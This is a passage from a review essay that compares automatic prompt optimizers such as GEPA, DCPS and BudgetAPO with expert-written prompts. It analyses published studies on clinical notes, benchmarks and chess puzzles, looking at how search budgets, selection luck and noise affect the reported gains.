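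In each round of optimization, a model wrote a summary with the current prompt, and an optimizer model compared it with the reference summary, suggested improvements and rewrote the prompt. The paper doesn't describe scoring several candidate prompts and keeping the best. It also doesn't say whether the people writing prompts could run their drafts, how long they worked or how many times they revised.

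In a second experiment, the physician and the laypeople edited the prompts that GPT-4 had written as the optimizer. The table gives two scores from 0 to 100 for how closely the resulting notes matched the references, averaged over the 14 sections. ROUGE-1 measures shared words, and the other score measures shared medical concepts.

| Prompts | GPT-3.5: words | GPT-3.5: concepts | GPT-4: words | GPT-4: concepts |
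|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 23.5 | 32.8 | 25.0 | 33.1 |
| Physician | 24.0 | 32.8 | 24.1 | 31.8 |
| Laypeople | 25.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-3.5 as optimizer | 24.2 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4 as optimizer | 27.9 | 36.9 | 30.0 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4, then physician | 26.9 | 36.6 | 28.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4, then laypeople | 26.7 | 33.4 | 28.3 | 32.7 |

When GPT-4 was the optimizer, its prompts beat the physician's on both measures and both target models, but GPT-3.5's prompts did no better overall than human-written ones. Both optimizer models are now years out of date.

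The averages also make GPT-4's gain look larger than it was for most notes. They count every section equally, whether it had 6 test examples or 368. With GPT-4 as the target model, 87% of the 5-point gain in shared words came from three sections: allergies, medications, and either the chief complaint or the diagnosis (the paper's tables label this section inconsistently). Weighting the sections by their number of examples shrinks the gain to about 2 points. On the patient's general history, one of the largest sections, GPT-4's prompt lowered the score by 4 points, while the physician's made almost no difference.

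Part of the gain may come from matching the format of the reference notes. Yao and colleagues found that the optimizer's prompts tended to make the model write "None" when a conversation contained no relevant information. That would help most in sections such as allergies, where there is often nothing to report.

On the medications section, the laypeople's prompt raised GPT-3.5's score for shared words from 20 to 48 but lowered its METEOR score, another measure of overlap with the reference, from 22 to 10. This result shows that format can strongly affect these scores, and that a prompt can apparently gain a lot on one measure without producing better notes.

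### Editing the optimizer's prompts

The physician's edits to GPT-4's prompts left the score for medical concepts about the same. They lowered the score for shared words by about a point, partly because the physician tended to remove the rule about writing "None". The laypeople's edits lowered the score for medical concepts by about 3 points on both target models, although one layperson's edits slightly raised the score for shared words on GPT-3.5. Subject knowledge had made little difference when people started from the generic prompt, but it seems to have helped the physician edit GPT-4's prompts without losing important content.

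The researchers also compared notes from the edited and unedited prompts on 100 randomly chosen cases. The physician preferred the edited version in 75 cases and the unedited one in 22, with no preference in 3. That margin is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the physician was judging the results of their own edits, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which notes came from which prompt, so the preference may reflect better notes, personal style or loyalty to their own work.

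Yao and colleagues recommend letting GPT-4 optimize the prompt first and having an expert adapt it afterwards. The scores support this order over having the physician write alone. With GPT-4 as the target model, the optimized prompts that the physician edited scored nearly 5 points higher on shared words and nearly 4 points higher on medical concepts than the prompts the physician wrote from the generic one. In the entrapment study, too, the best prompt was one that a person edited slightly after DSPy had finished.

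### When experts and optimizers share the work

An expert can also write the seed prompt and let an optimizer refine it. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues think this might work better than either method alone for quality assessment, where the expert prompts found more errors and GEPA's described them better. They didn't test the combination.

An optimizer may have little to add to a good seed prompt. In a pilot for *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) gave hand-tuned seed prompts to GEPA and to SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a separate document of advice for the model. Neither optimizer found an improvement, so the researchers used one-line seeds in their main experiments to give the optimizers more room to change the prompt.

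Starting from the expert's prompt still has a practical advantage, because an optimizer that can return its seed will keep the expert's version unless another prompt scores higher on the validation set. The main risk is that the new prompt scored higher by luck and does worse on new examples. The expert can reduce that risk by reading the new prompt, as the physician did.

People can also take part during the search. The users of *Promptimizer*, who matched an automatic optimizer's accuracy, could tell the system which mistakes mattered most and give general guidance. The system then changed only the rules most closely related to that feedback, so that users could follow the changes. In a later three-week trial, ten YouTube creators built filters this way for their own comments, and six kept using the tool or were interested in doing so. The trial suggests that the method is useful, but it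 didn't compare the creators with an optimizer working alone.

When an expert and an optimizer work on the same prompt, it is more useful to ask how much each adds to the other's work than which of them won. The answer can depend on the measure. In Yao and colleagues' study, the physician's edits slightly lowered the overlap with reference notes but produced notes that the physician preferred. A combined prompt also takes more effort, since it uses both the expert's time and the optimizer's rollouts. To show that combining them is worthwhile, researchers would have to compare it with giving the expert more hours or the optimizer more rollouts. Neither the Smartling study nor the clinical one did this.

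People write most working prompts, often with help from language models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed the developers of 53 deployed AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks over several steps. People had written the prompts by hand for 34% of the agents and drafted them with a language model's help for 45%. Only 9% used a prompt optimizer. In separate interviews, one of 20 teams had explored automated optimization, and practitioners said they preferred methods they could control and understand. Translation specialists don't seem to have adopted optimizers more widely. Smartling's *What We Learned at EAMT 2026* (2026) reports that most visitors to the company's conference poster hadn't heard of the prompt optimizer GEPA.

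## How much of the gain comes from sampling and selection

Optimizers draft several prompts and keep the best, and most also do something more elaborate, such as studying errors, combining good prompts or training the model that writes them. A person with labelled examples could do much the same by hand if the gains come mostly from drafting and selecting, but would struggle to match gains that come from the elaborate part. Several research teams have tested where the gains come from by removing the elaborate part and measuring how well the rest performs.

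### Drafting and selecting alone

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, built a control called DCPS (Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search). It follows APE's recipe, but Chen uses it to find out what other optimizers add to that recipe. It repeats four stages:

1. It draws a few labelled examples at random and puts them in a request for a prompt.
2. A model writes a candidate prompt from that request.
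3. The target model runs with the candidate on a fixed set of validation examples.
4. The program keeps the candidate if it scores higher than the best one so far.

The weights of the model that writes the prompts never change. The model also receives no information about how earlier prompts scored or which errors they caused, so its twentieth draft is on average no better than its first. The sampled examples don't appear in the finished prompt unless the model copies them into it.

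### Against reinforcement learning

Chen first tested the control against *StablePrompt* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an optimizer that trains its prompt writer. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust the writer's weights after each batch of prompts, so that prompts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. It also saves a version of the writer that has done well and returns to it if training goes wrong.

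Chen froze the model that writes the prompts and kept StablePrompt's way of sampling examples, scoring prompts and retaining the best. Gemma-1.1-7B, a small open model, wrote and used the prompts. The table gives average scores in per cent and the cost of a run. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Tasks | With training | Frozen | 95% interval for the difference | Cost with training | Cost frozen |
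|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE/SuperGLUE classification | 76.7 | 77.1 | −2.3 to +2.0 | $5.96 | $1.93 |
| BIG-Bench classification | 57.6 | 57.2 | −0.7 to +1.6 | $4.76 | $1.35 |
| BIG-Bench text generation | 63.0 | 60.7 | +0.2 to +4.4 | $2.76 | $1.06 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 55.9 | 54.1 | +1.0 to +2.7 | $9.57 | $2.63 |
| Instruction induction, 30 epochs | 48.7 | 44.3 | +0.2 to +8.7 | $9.98 | $1.10 |
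| Instruction induction, frozen writer run for 100 epochs | – | 48.6 | −2.7 to +2.6 | – | $5.90 |

Training the writer made no detectable difference on the two classification sets but added 2 to 4 points on the others. On instruction induction, the frozen writer matched the trained one when Chen ran it for more than three times as long. Chen didn't give the trained writer the same extension, which might have put it ahead again.

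The frozen version costs less on classification because it runs on cheaper hardware, not because it needs fewer drafts. On GLUE/SuperGLUE, it took 4.8 hours and the trained version took 4.0, but because the frozen version required no training, Chen could run it on a processor that cost about $0.40 an hour instead of $1.50.

Most of StablePrompt's original 6-point lead over APE probably came from differences in how the researchers sampled, selected or reported prompts, not from reinforcement learning. Kwon and colleagues reported averages of 76.4% for StablePrompt, 70.1% for APE and 65.2% for manual prompts on six classification tasks. Chen's control, which is essentially APE with StablePrompt's sampling and selection, scored 77.1%.

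Kwon and colleagues used a fixed manual prompt for each task, but for StablePrompt they tested the five prompts with the highest training scores and reported the best test result. Even so, the manual prompt scored almost 4 points higher on one of the six tasks.

### Against GEPA

For the second test, Chen compared DCPS with GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reading errors, on the six benchmarks that GEPA's designers had used. Chen counts each call that writes a prompt as a rollout, along with each call that tests one, which gives

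rollouts = (validation examples + 1) × iterations.

On HotpotQA, DCPS ran for 20 iterations. Each iteration used one call to write a candidate prompt and 50 to test it, one per example, for a total of 1,020 rollouts. The table gives test scores with GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | Unoptimized | DCPS | GEPA | DCPS rollouts | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
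| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 620 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 7,068 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 920 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 320 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 620 | 1,839 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 1,761 | 3,936 |

DCPS matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer rollouts and at 32% lower cost. With Qwen3 8B, it averaged 62.1% and GEPA 62.5%.

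The tie between DCPS and GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini depends on which HoVer run is counted. DCPS first used 620 rollouts on HoVer and scored only 45.7%. Chen considered that budget too small and reported a second run with about as many rollouts as GEPA. If the first run is counted instead, DCPS averages 59.6% with about 690 rollouts per benchmark, 1.5 points below GEPA. It still achieves 86% of GEPA's gain over the unoptimized prompts with 17% of the rollouts.

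GEPA's 6-point lead on HotpotQA also depends on the budget. When Chen gave DCPS 6,120 rollouts, or 120 drafts, it reached 63.7%, 1.3 points behind GEPA. On Qwen3 8B, the extra drafts didn't help, and GEPA stayed 3 points ahead. GEPA may benefit from reading errors on HotpotQA because a wrong answer can come from any of several steps, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading errors from that of the other parts of GEPA's search.

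More drafts can also make the result worse. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts raised DCPS's validation scores but lowered its test scores. On IFBench, the prompt DCPS chose scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test. Chen attributes such gaps partly to luck in selection. But with 20 equally good drafts, 30 validation examples and accuracy near 50%, luck would add only about 17 points to the chosen draft's validation score, so the test questions were probably also harder or of a different kind.

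Chen says this second study compares cost and performance rather than ranking methods at matched budgets. The GPT-4.1 Mini tie comes from a single seed (one random starting point), so another run could break it in either direction. When several runs were logged, Chen reported the one with the best validation score, and the rollout totals don't seem to include the others.

### Prompts with a median length of five words

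DCPS used fewer rollouts than GEPA on most benchmarks, but a very small budget can stop GEPA from searching at all. This happened in most GEPA runs under Liu and colleagues' 250-call limit. The table averages their results over five target models and seven benchmarks.

| Optimizer | Test score | Runs that returned the seed |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed prompt) | 59.0% | – |
| GrIPS | 59.8% | 16% |
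| GEPA | 59.9% | 86% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0% | 0% |
| aPSF | 61.2% | 0% |
| OPRO | 61.5% | 24% |
| BudgetAPO | 63.5% | 13% |

The prompts GEPA returned had a median length of five words, because most of its runs returned the five-word seed prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." The median for BudgetAPO, the researchers' own optimizer, was 204 words.

GEPA's score at 250 calls therefore mostly reflects an unoptimized prompt. With Gemma-4-31B as the target model, GEPA reached 71.9% at 1,000 calls, about the same as BudgetAPO's 71.6% at 250.

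BudgetAPO uses 16 calls to measure how much scores vary across examples, then chooses how many examples to score each prompt on. In each round, the optimizer model reads up to three failures and writes two new prompts. The budget allows 11 rounds (22 new prompts) with 10 examples per prompt, but only 4 rounds (8 new prompts) with 25.

Liu and colleagues also tried removing the failures and replacing the detailed request with a plain request to raise the score. On Gemma-4-31B, this lowered the average from 71.6% to 70.0%. The seed scored 65.6%, so the plain version kept almost three-quarters of the gain. This control removes less than DCPS does, because the optimizer model still revised the best prompt so far and was given its score.

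Much of this gain may come from describing the task. The optimizer model received a task description, but the seed prompt contained none of it. One winning HotpotQA prompt, for example, includes a warning that extra words lower the score and an instruction to give the shortest possible answer.

### What scores and errors add

In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers at equal budgets, allowing each one 30 scored prompts per run. They ran each optimizer 30 times on ten tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model. Averaging their published scores over the tasks gives 57.3% for APE-style sampling, which ignores earlier results, and 56.8% for OPRO, which uses them. Versions of Promptbreeder and TextGrad, which revise earlier prompts, averaged 54.0% and 55.1%. Their own method, which builds a statistical model of which kinds of prompt score well, had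 the highest average, 58.8%.

Independent drafting did better than three of the four more elaborate methods and came within 1.5 points of the fourth. But Lin and colleagues gave the optimizers only an overall score for each prompt, so none could learn from individual errors. They also reported scores on the same examples they used to select prompts, so every method's score includes some luck.

Showing a model its errors seems to help on some tasks, though not always because the model sees the right answers. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise its prompts after reading its answers to science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. On two of the three datasets, this worked better than asking for an improved prompt without showing any data. Yet replacing the correct answers in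 the feedback with wrong ones caused no significant loss. They think the feedback mostly led to general advice, such as to reason step by step or answer concisely, and rarely to lessons from a particular question.

In their main experiment, they also found no significant benefit from using 50 validation questions to choose among three revisions. This is weak evidence against attributing most gains to selection, because they ran only five trials of each version with selection. Each comparison had an 18% chance of detecting even a large effect.

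Researchers who use language models to search for computer programs have run similar controls. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat a specialized system on four of nine mathematical problems.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one attempt by an evolutionary system, which edits earlier programs, used about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It led by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem where successive edits kept improving the result. Rollout counts such as Chen's can obscure similar differences in token use.

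### A prediction about human writers

If much of an optimizer's gain comes from selection, a person should get part of that gain by drafting and scoring several prompts. None of these studies had people do this, so they can't show how much it would help.

The gain from selection alone is hard to estimate from DCPS. Even an average draft may beat an unoptimized prompt because it describes the task, and selection then improves on the average draft. Chen reports the combined gain but not how well the average draft did. An expert's first prompt would already describe the task, so the expert would benefit only from the selection step.

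Liu and colleagues roughly measured that gain. On test examples not used in the search, BudgetAPO's chosen prompt beat the average of the candidates they re-tested by a median of 1.7 points. This probably understates the gain over a typical draft, since they re-tested mainly the candidates that scored best during the search. With a spread of 5 points between drafts, the best-of-fifty formula predicts a gain of 5.7 points from choosing among 20 drafts tested on 50 examples each.

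A person might therefore gain roughly 2 to 6 points by scoring 20 drafts and picking the best instead of submitting one untested. At 15 minutes per draft, this would take five hours of writing and 1,000 rollouts, about as many as DCPS used on HotpotQA. The gain would be smaller if the drafts were similar. It could be larger if the person read the errors after each draft and revised it, which DCPS cannot do.

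The person would also need enough examples to tell good drafts from lucky ones. When Hu and Tang selected among model-written prompts on 16 examples, only 1 to 51% of the winner's lead over the average candidate remained on fresh examples. Elaborate optimizers have the same problem. With 16 validation examples, GEPA's validation gains were up to 26 points too high, and MIPROv2's were up to 7 points too high.

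The prediction also does not imply that a person who selects among drafts would beat an optimizer. In the entrapment study, the engineer scored 18 versions of his prompt and read the errors, but still did worse than DSPy.

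## Optimizers and hand-written prompts on the models of 2026

Trying more drafts helps only if some of them work better than others. Recent models do well on many tasks with a one-line instruction, which may leave little for a better prompt to add, whether a person or an optimizer writes it. Several studies from 2026 measured how much room for improvement is left. Most of them compared optimizers only with an unoptimized prompt, but one also tested a hand-written prompt.

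### Three kinds of prompt on the same day

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested an unoptimized prompt, a hand-written prompt and several optimizers on financial analysis, extracting information from contracts, and mathematics. Their main target model was qwen3.8-flash with reasoning mode on.

Yang and Li compared scores only within the same day, because a model can change while its name stays the same. One prompt for graduate-level science questions scored 0.87, then 0.65 two days later, a drop they attribute to a change on the provider's side. They also found that a commercial gateway, a service that passes requests on to various models, had used a different model during an outage. Changes like these could decide a comparison if researchers test an expert's prompt and an optimizer's on different days. On ordinary days, rerunning the unoptimized prompt changed its score by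 up to 0.007, so Yang and Li treat gains of up to 0.01 as noise.

The table shows average scores with qwen3.8-flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and Li's own optimizer divides a prompt into parts, such as the role, the constraints and the demonstrations, and tries alternatives for each. One version starts from the unoptimized prompt, while the other first changes that prompt according to rules about the target model's strengths and weaknesses.

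| Task | Unoptimized | Hand-written | Search from the unoptimized prompt | Search from the rule-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.6666 | 0.6685 | 0.6664 | 0.3085 |
| Contracts | 0.9771 | 0.9775 | 0.9771 | 0.7035 |
| Mathematics | 0.8436 | 0.8438 | 0.8436 | 0.7769 |

The hand-written prompt scored less than 0.002 higher than the unoptimized one on every task, well within the noise. GEPA, which rewrites prompts based on their failures, gained 0.0024 on financial analysis, also within the noise. Neither the hand-written prompt nor the optimizers measurably improved on the unoptimized prompt. Similarly, all three kinds of prompt scored about the same on average in Smartling's translation test.

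Yang and Li also treat the 0.7009 scored by another optimizer, ESPO, as noise, although it is 0.034 above the unoptimized score in the table. That makes sense only if the unoptimized prompt scored about 0.70 on the day they ran ESPO, and the paper's tables don't show such a score for this model.

Starting from the rule-based prompt lowered performance. On financial analysis, three of five runs ended with scores near 0.13. Comparing the finished prompt's score with the unoptimized prompt's before using it would have revealed the problem. Yang and Li built an elaborate selection rule for this purpose, but over 77 later decisions it did worse than keeping the prompt with the highest validation score.

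### The exception on gpt-6

On gpt-6, an OpenAI model, GEPA did much better, scoring 0.8914 on financial analysis against 0.7039 for the unoptimized prompt. That is a gain of 0.19, but Yang and Li report 0.14 because they use a second evaluation of the same GEPA prompt, which scored 0.8441.

| Prompt (gpt-6, financial analysis) | Score |
|---|---|
| Unoptimized, tested with the hand-written prompt | 0.6862 |
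| Hand-written | 0.6971 |
| Unoptimized, tested with GEPA | 0.7039 |
| GEPA, first evaluation | 0.8914 |
| GEPA, second evaluation | 0.8441 |
| GEPA, without its section on scoring rules | 0.8092 |

Yang and Li estimate that about 0.035 of the gain came from GEPA reconstructing the scoring rubric from feedback on its failures. This estimate is rough, because the two evaluations of the same prompt differ by 0.047.

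GEPA's lead over the hand-written prompt is the clearest win for an optimizer in Yang and Li's study. Even the lowest GEPA score is 0.11 above the hand-written prompt's. Yang and Li ran the two at different times, but the gap is four times the day-to-day drift they usually saw.

The published figures are consistent with a score that weights accuracy and format equally. The unoptimized prompt already had a perfect format score, so the whole gain came from accuracy, which rose from 0.41 to 0.69 in the second evaluation. According to Yang and Li, the new instructions clarified accounting terms and the order of the calculations. GEPA inferred these clarifications from failures, but a person who knew how the scorer defined the terms could have written them too.

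ESPO adopts a new prompt only if it passes a statistical check. On the same task, it left the prompt unchanged and scored 0.7021, so the gain depended on the optimizer as well as the model.

### Twenty test examples and an unknown writer

By default, Yang and Li used 5 examples for development, 8 for validation and 20 for the test. The noise band of 0.007 measures how much a score changes when the same prompt runs again on the same 20 examples, not how much it would change with 20 different ones. By Miller's formula, a test with 20 shared examples can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, if answers are simply right or wrong and the prompts disagree on a tenth of them. Partial credit may make this test somewhat more sensitive, but it could still miss a difference of several points between the hand-written and unoptimized prompts.

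Yang and Li's optimizers also had a small search budget and few training examples. The default budget was 8, which is tiny whether it counts prompts or rollouts, since GEPA's designers used thousands of rollouts in their experiments. In *MAGE*, error-driven optimizers given 30 training examples did worse than fixed prompts, and Yang and Li's had fewer than 15. Their failure on qwen3.8-flash may therefore be due to these limits as much as to a lack of room for improvement.

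The paper describes the human prompt only as "hand-written". It doesn't give the writer's name or skills, or report any hours, drafts or test results. Yang and Li designed the scoring rubric, so if one of them also wrote the prompt, that person knew exactly what would score well. If somebody else wrote it in five minutes, its tie with the unoptimized prompt tells us little about experts.

### Knowledge, output length and format

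Yang and Li use the word headroom for the distance between a model's current score and what it could reach, and they distinguish three kinds:

- **Knowledge headroom**: the model lacks a fact or an ability that the task requires.
- **Physical headroom**: the model runs out of space, for example because a limit cuts off its answer.
- **Protocol headroom**: the model could do the task but misreads the instructions or returns the answer in the wrong form.

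They argue that a better prompt can help only with the third. To test physical headroom, they limited answers to 150 tokens. The score fell to about 0.15, and none of the six optimization methods raised it.

The knowledge test used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Every method got 2 or 3 of 30 questions right, and there was no significant difference between GEPA and the unoptimized prompt in a larger test of 100 questions. GEPA added rules about the subjects, including conventions for writing chemical structures, but these didn't help on new questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GEPA went through 28 rounds without finding a prompt worth keeping.

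Experts who write prompts by hand face the same limits. They can add a missing fact to the prompt if many questions depend on it, but they can't add the answer to every question an examiner might ask.

This paper has weaker evidence that prompts fix format problems. Its experiments on real models mostly cover the first two kinds of headroom, and the one large gain was on gpt-6, where the format was already perfect. An earlier study provides better evidence.

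### A coin flip with one exception

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimizers on four tasks, with three runs per task and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model. Each optimizer had 20 training questions and tried about 100 candidate prompts. In 49% of the 72 runs, the finished prompt scored below the unoptimized one.

On one task, based on the HelpSteer2 dataset, all six optimizers improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. The researchers attribute this to the task rewarding an answer format that the model could produce but didn't use unless told to. If every run on that task succeeded, about 35 of the other 54 runs failed.

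The optimizers did no better on Amazon's Nova Lite. Of the 24 combinations of six optimizers and four tasks, 14 scored below the unoptimized prompt, 7 scored above it and 3 scored the same. A version of Promptbreeder had the highest average over the four tasks, 72.9, compared with 72.3 without optimization.

The study lists a manual baseline but reports no scores for it, so it can't show whether a person would have found the required format without a search.

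Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the prompts in a system with several model calls depend on each other. They combined ten prompts for one call with ten for the next and scored the pairs. The best prompt for one call didn't depend significantly on the prompt for the other. If that holds more widely, a person can improve such a system one prompt at a time, without the joint search that optimizers such as MIPROv2 perform.

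They recommend writing 10 to 20 candidate prompts before paying for an optimizer, and checking whether the best one beats the unoptimized prompt by more than 2 points. This test takes about ten minutes and costs $5, but it needs more examples than those figures suggest. When each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, the best of ten equally good prompts beats their average by 2 points through luck alone. With right-or-wrong answers and 70% accuracy, getting the error that low takes about 1,200 examples per prompt, or somewhat fewer if all prompts are tested on the same examples.

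### Eight models playing chess

A task can also leave plenty of room for improvement that a better prompt can't provide. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six optimizers on eight models, using 1,118 chess puzzles, half for optimization and half for testing. Each optimizer ran three times on each model, except for one that couldn't run on one of the models, which made 141 runs in total. All runs started from the instruction to solve the puzzle "by finding the single best move", and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the new instructions.

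The table gives the percentage of the 559 test puzzles solved. The third column is the average across all the optimizers. Optimizers that returned the seed unchanged are included with the seed's score.

| Target model | Seed prompt | Average optimizer | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
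| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 31.4 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 29.9 | 31.7 (seed unchanged) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 32.7 |

Seven of the eight models scored higher with their best optimizer, but only four of the gains were significant. The other three were less than a point. Picking the best of six optimizers by their test scores would produce gains of about that size even if none of them helped. On GPT-5.6 Luna, two optimizers returned the seed prompt in every run and the other four lowered the average score. Over all eight models, the average optimizer gained half a point.

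The largest gain, on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, came mostly from demonstrations. The simplest optimizer, which only adds puzzles that the model has already solved, raised the score by 6.1 points, compared with 7.6 for the best optimizer. GEPA wrote much longer instructions but gained less than a point. On GPT-5.6 Luna, however, the simplest optimizer lowered the score by 8.5 points, so a writer can't assume that demonstrations help without testing them on each model.

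Lesort and colleagues state that they deliberately chose a minimal seed prompt and didn't test whether optimizers beat the best manual prompts. The optimizers also got some of their chess knowledge from people. When a model chose a legal but wrong move, it received feedback, written by the researchers, to reconsider checks, captures and threats. This is standard advice for beginners, and a chess player would probably have included it in the first draft of a prompt.

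Prompts also gave uneven results when moved to other models. Of 49 transfers from one model to another, 31 raised the score and 16 lowered it. The prompt from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven others, including DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which reached 17.6%, higher than any optimizer achieved on that model directly. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

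### Why an edit helps or hurts

A hand-written seed prompt can also achieve the easy gains before the optimizer starts. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, the hand-written instructions that an optimizer failed to improve already specified the answer format, for example by allowing only "True" or "False", so the optimizer had little formatting left to correct.

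The optimizer gained at most 1.5 points on any of the mathematics, reading and social reasoning tasks. On mathematics, adding the five most similar solved examples to each question raised accuracy from 54.5% to 66.0%. The study didn't test this gain for significance, because it compared only the two best setups on each task, which on mathematics were nearly identical versions of the same method. But the gain is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The target model, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, so this result may not carry over to newer models.

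In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy runs on five models, including GPT-5.2, and recorded how each revision changed accuracy. To study individual edits, they compared revisions that contained a certain kind of edit with revisions that didn't.

An optimizer may make some edits more often when a prompt is already long or when accuracy is low, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each edit was, given the earlier prompt, and gave less weight to the more likely ones. Four associations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

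| Edit | Tasks | Difference in accuracy gain | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General directives such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points | Mostly one of two datasets |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points | Both datasets |
| More redundant or irrelevant text | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points | One dataset |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 points | One dataset |

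The arithmetic result is the largest and among the least certain. Before the adjustment, the difference was 27.7 points on one dataset and 1.9 on the other. Models already solved 97% of these problems on average, so an edit could lower accuracy far more than it could raise it. Gong and Wen also point out that optimizers may add such directives when a prompt is already performing poorly, so the directives could be a result of the poor performance rather than its cause.

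People also add "make sure to" and "be concise" to their prompts, often after seeing a single bad answer. If these edits make the prompt worse, a writer who never scores the drafts won't find out. The engineer in the entrapment study made a similar mistake when he turned one wrong label into a general rule.

Gong and Wen also ran a small test of a human-designed prompt that asked for structured reasoning and a clearly marked final answer. It raised a small, older model's accuracy on 25 word problems from 28% to 60%. Such simple advice can still help weak models greatly, but in Yang and Li's tests neither a hand-written prompt nor most optimizers improved a strong model's results.

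### Agents that work like prompt engineers

Most optimizers follow a fixed procedure for choosing which prompt to revise, when to test it and which one to return. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves these decisions to a language model. Its agent, ReASearch, can run the target model on examples it chooses, read the answers, analyse them with Python code and keep a file of lessons. It can also request a validation score, but it doesn't see the individual validation answers. When the researchers showed it those answers, it overfitted to them and its test score on competition mathematics fell by about 2 points.

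The table compares the agent with GEPA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts for both, and both had the same limit on calls to the target model. Scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Target model | Call limit | Seed | GEPA | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 mini | 1,000 | 46.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
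| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 5,000 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | GPT-5 | 300 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 53.3 |

The agent led on all four benchmarks, but by less than 2 points on three of them. On the fourth, Terminal-Bench, it led by 11 points, or five of 45 test tasks. The target models are older than the model that wrote the prompts, so these gains don't measure how much better prompts could improve the newest models.

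The agent's method is more relevant to the comparison with people. On HotpotQA, it sorted 126 failures by cause and found that 57 answers were too long, for example a full sentence when the reference answer was "no". It then wrote an instruction to give the shortest phrase that answers the question. Later, it reran its best prompt on the validation set and scored 4.2 points lower. From then on, it required consistent gains of 3 to 5 points before treating a change as real.

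On Terminal-Bench, three changes made together lowered the score. The agent traced the drop to one of them, restored the earlier prompt and added one sentence, which produced the best result of the run. On AIME, it noted that extra mathematical advice helped on training problems but hurt on validation problems, and it began to shorten the prompt.

The engineer in the entrapment study worked in much the same way. He spent 20 hours on one task, while a full run of the agent costs less than $20, the price of about 20 minutes of an expert's time at $60 an hour. The agent's notes seem to matter, since its score fell from 53.3% to 48.1% on Terminal-Bench and from 52.0% to 49.3% on AIME when it ran without this memory.

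The agent also chooses its final prompt by judgment, as a person might. On AIME, it submitted a new combination of earlier prompts that it had never validated. The combination scored 52.0%, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The difference is four answers out of 150, so it doesn't prove that choosing by judgment works better than choosing by validation score.

Li and colleagues show that an agent can carry out the steps of a prompt engineer's work. They didn't test a human engineer, so their results don't show that the agent does these steps better than an expert would with the same data and the same number of calls.

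### What "hand-written" means when an agent can help

Agents like this one make it harder to define a human baseline. Suppose the shop's clerk drafts a prompt for sorting emails, gives an agent 300 labelled emails and asks it to find and fix the errors. The clerk reads the result, deletes one rule that contradicts the shop's policy and submits the prompt. One researcher might record this as a human prompt and another as an optimizer's prompt with human editing. If the prompt ties with GEPA's, the first researcher would report that people match optimizers, even though the comparison was mainly between two optimizers.

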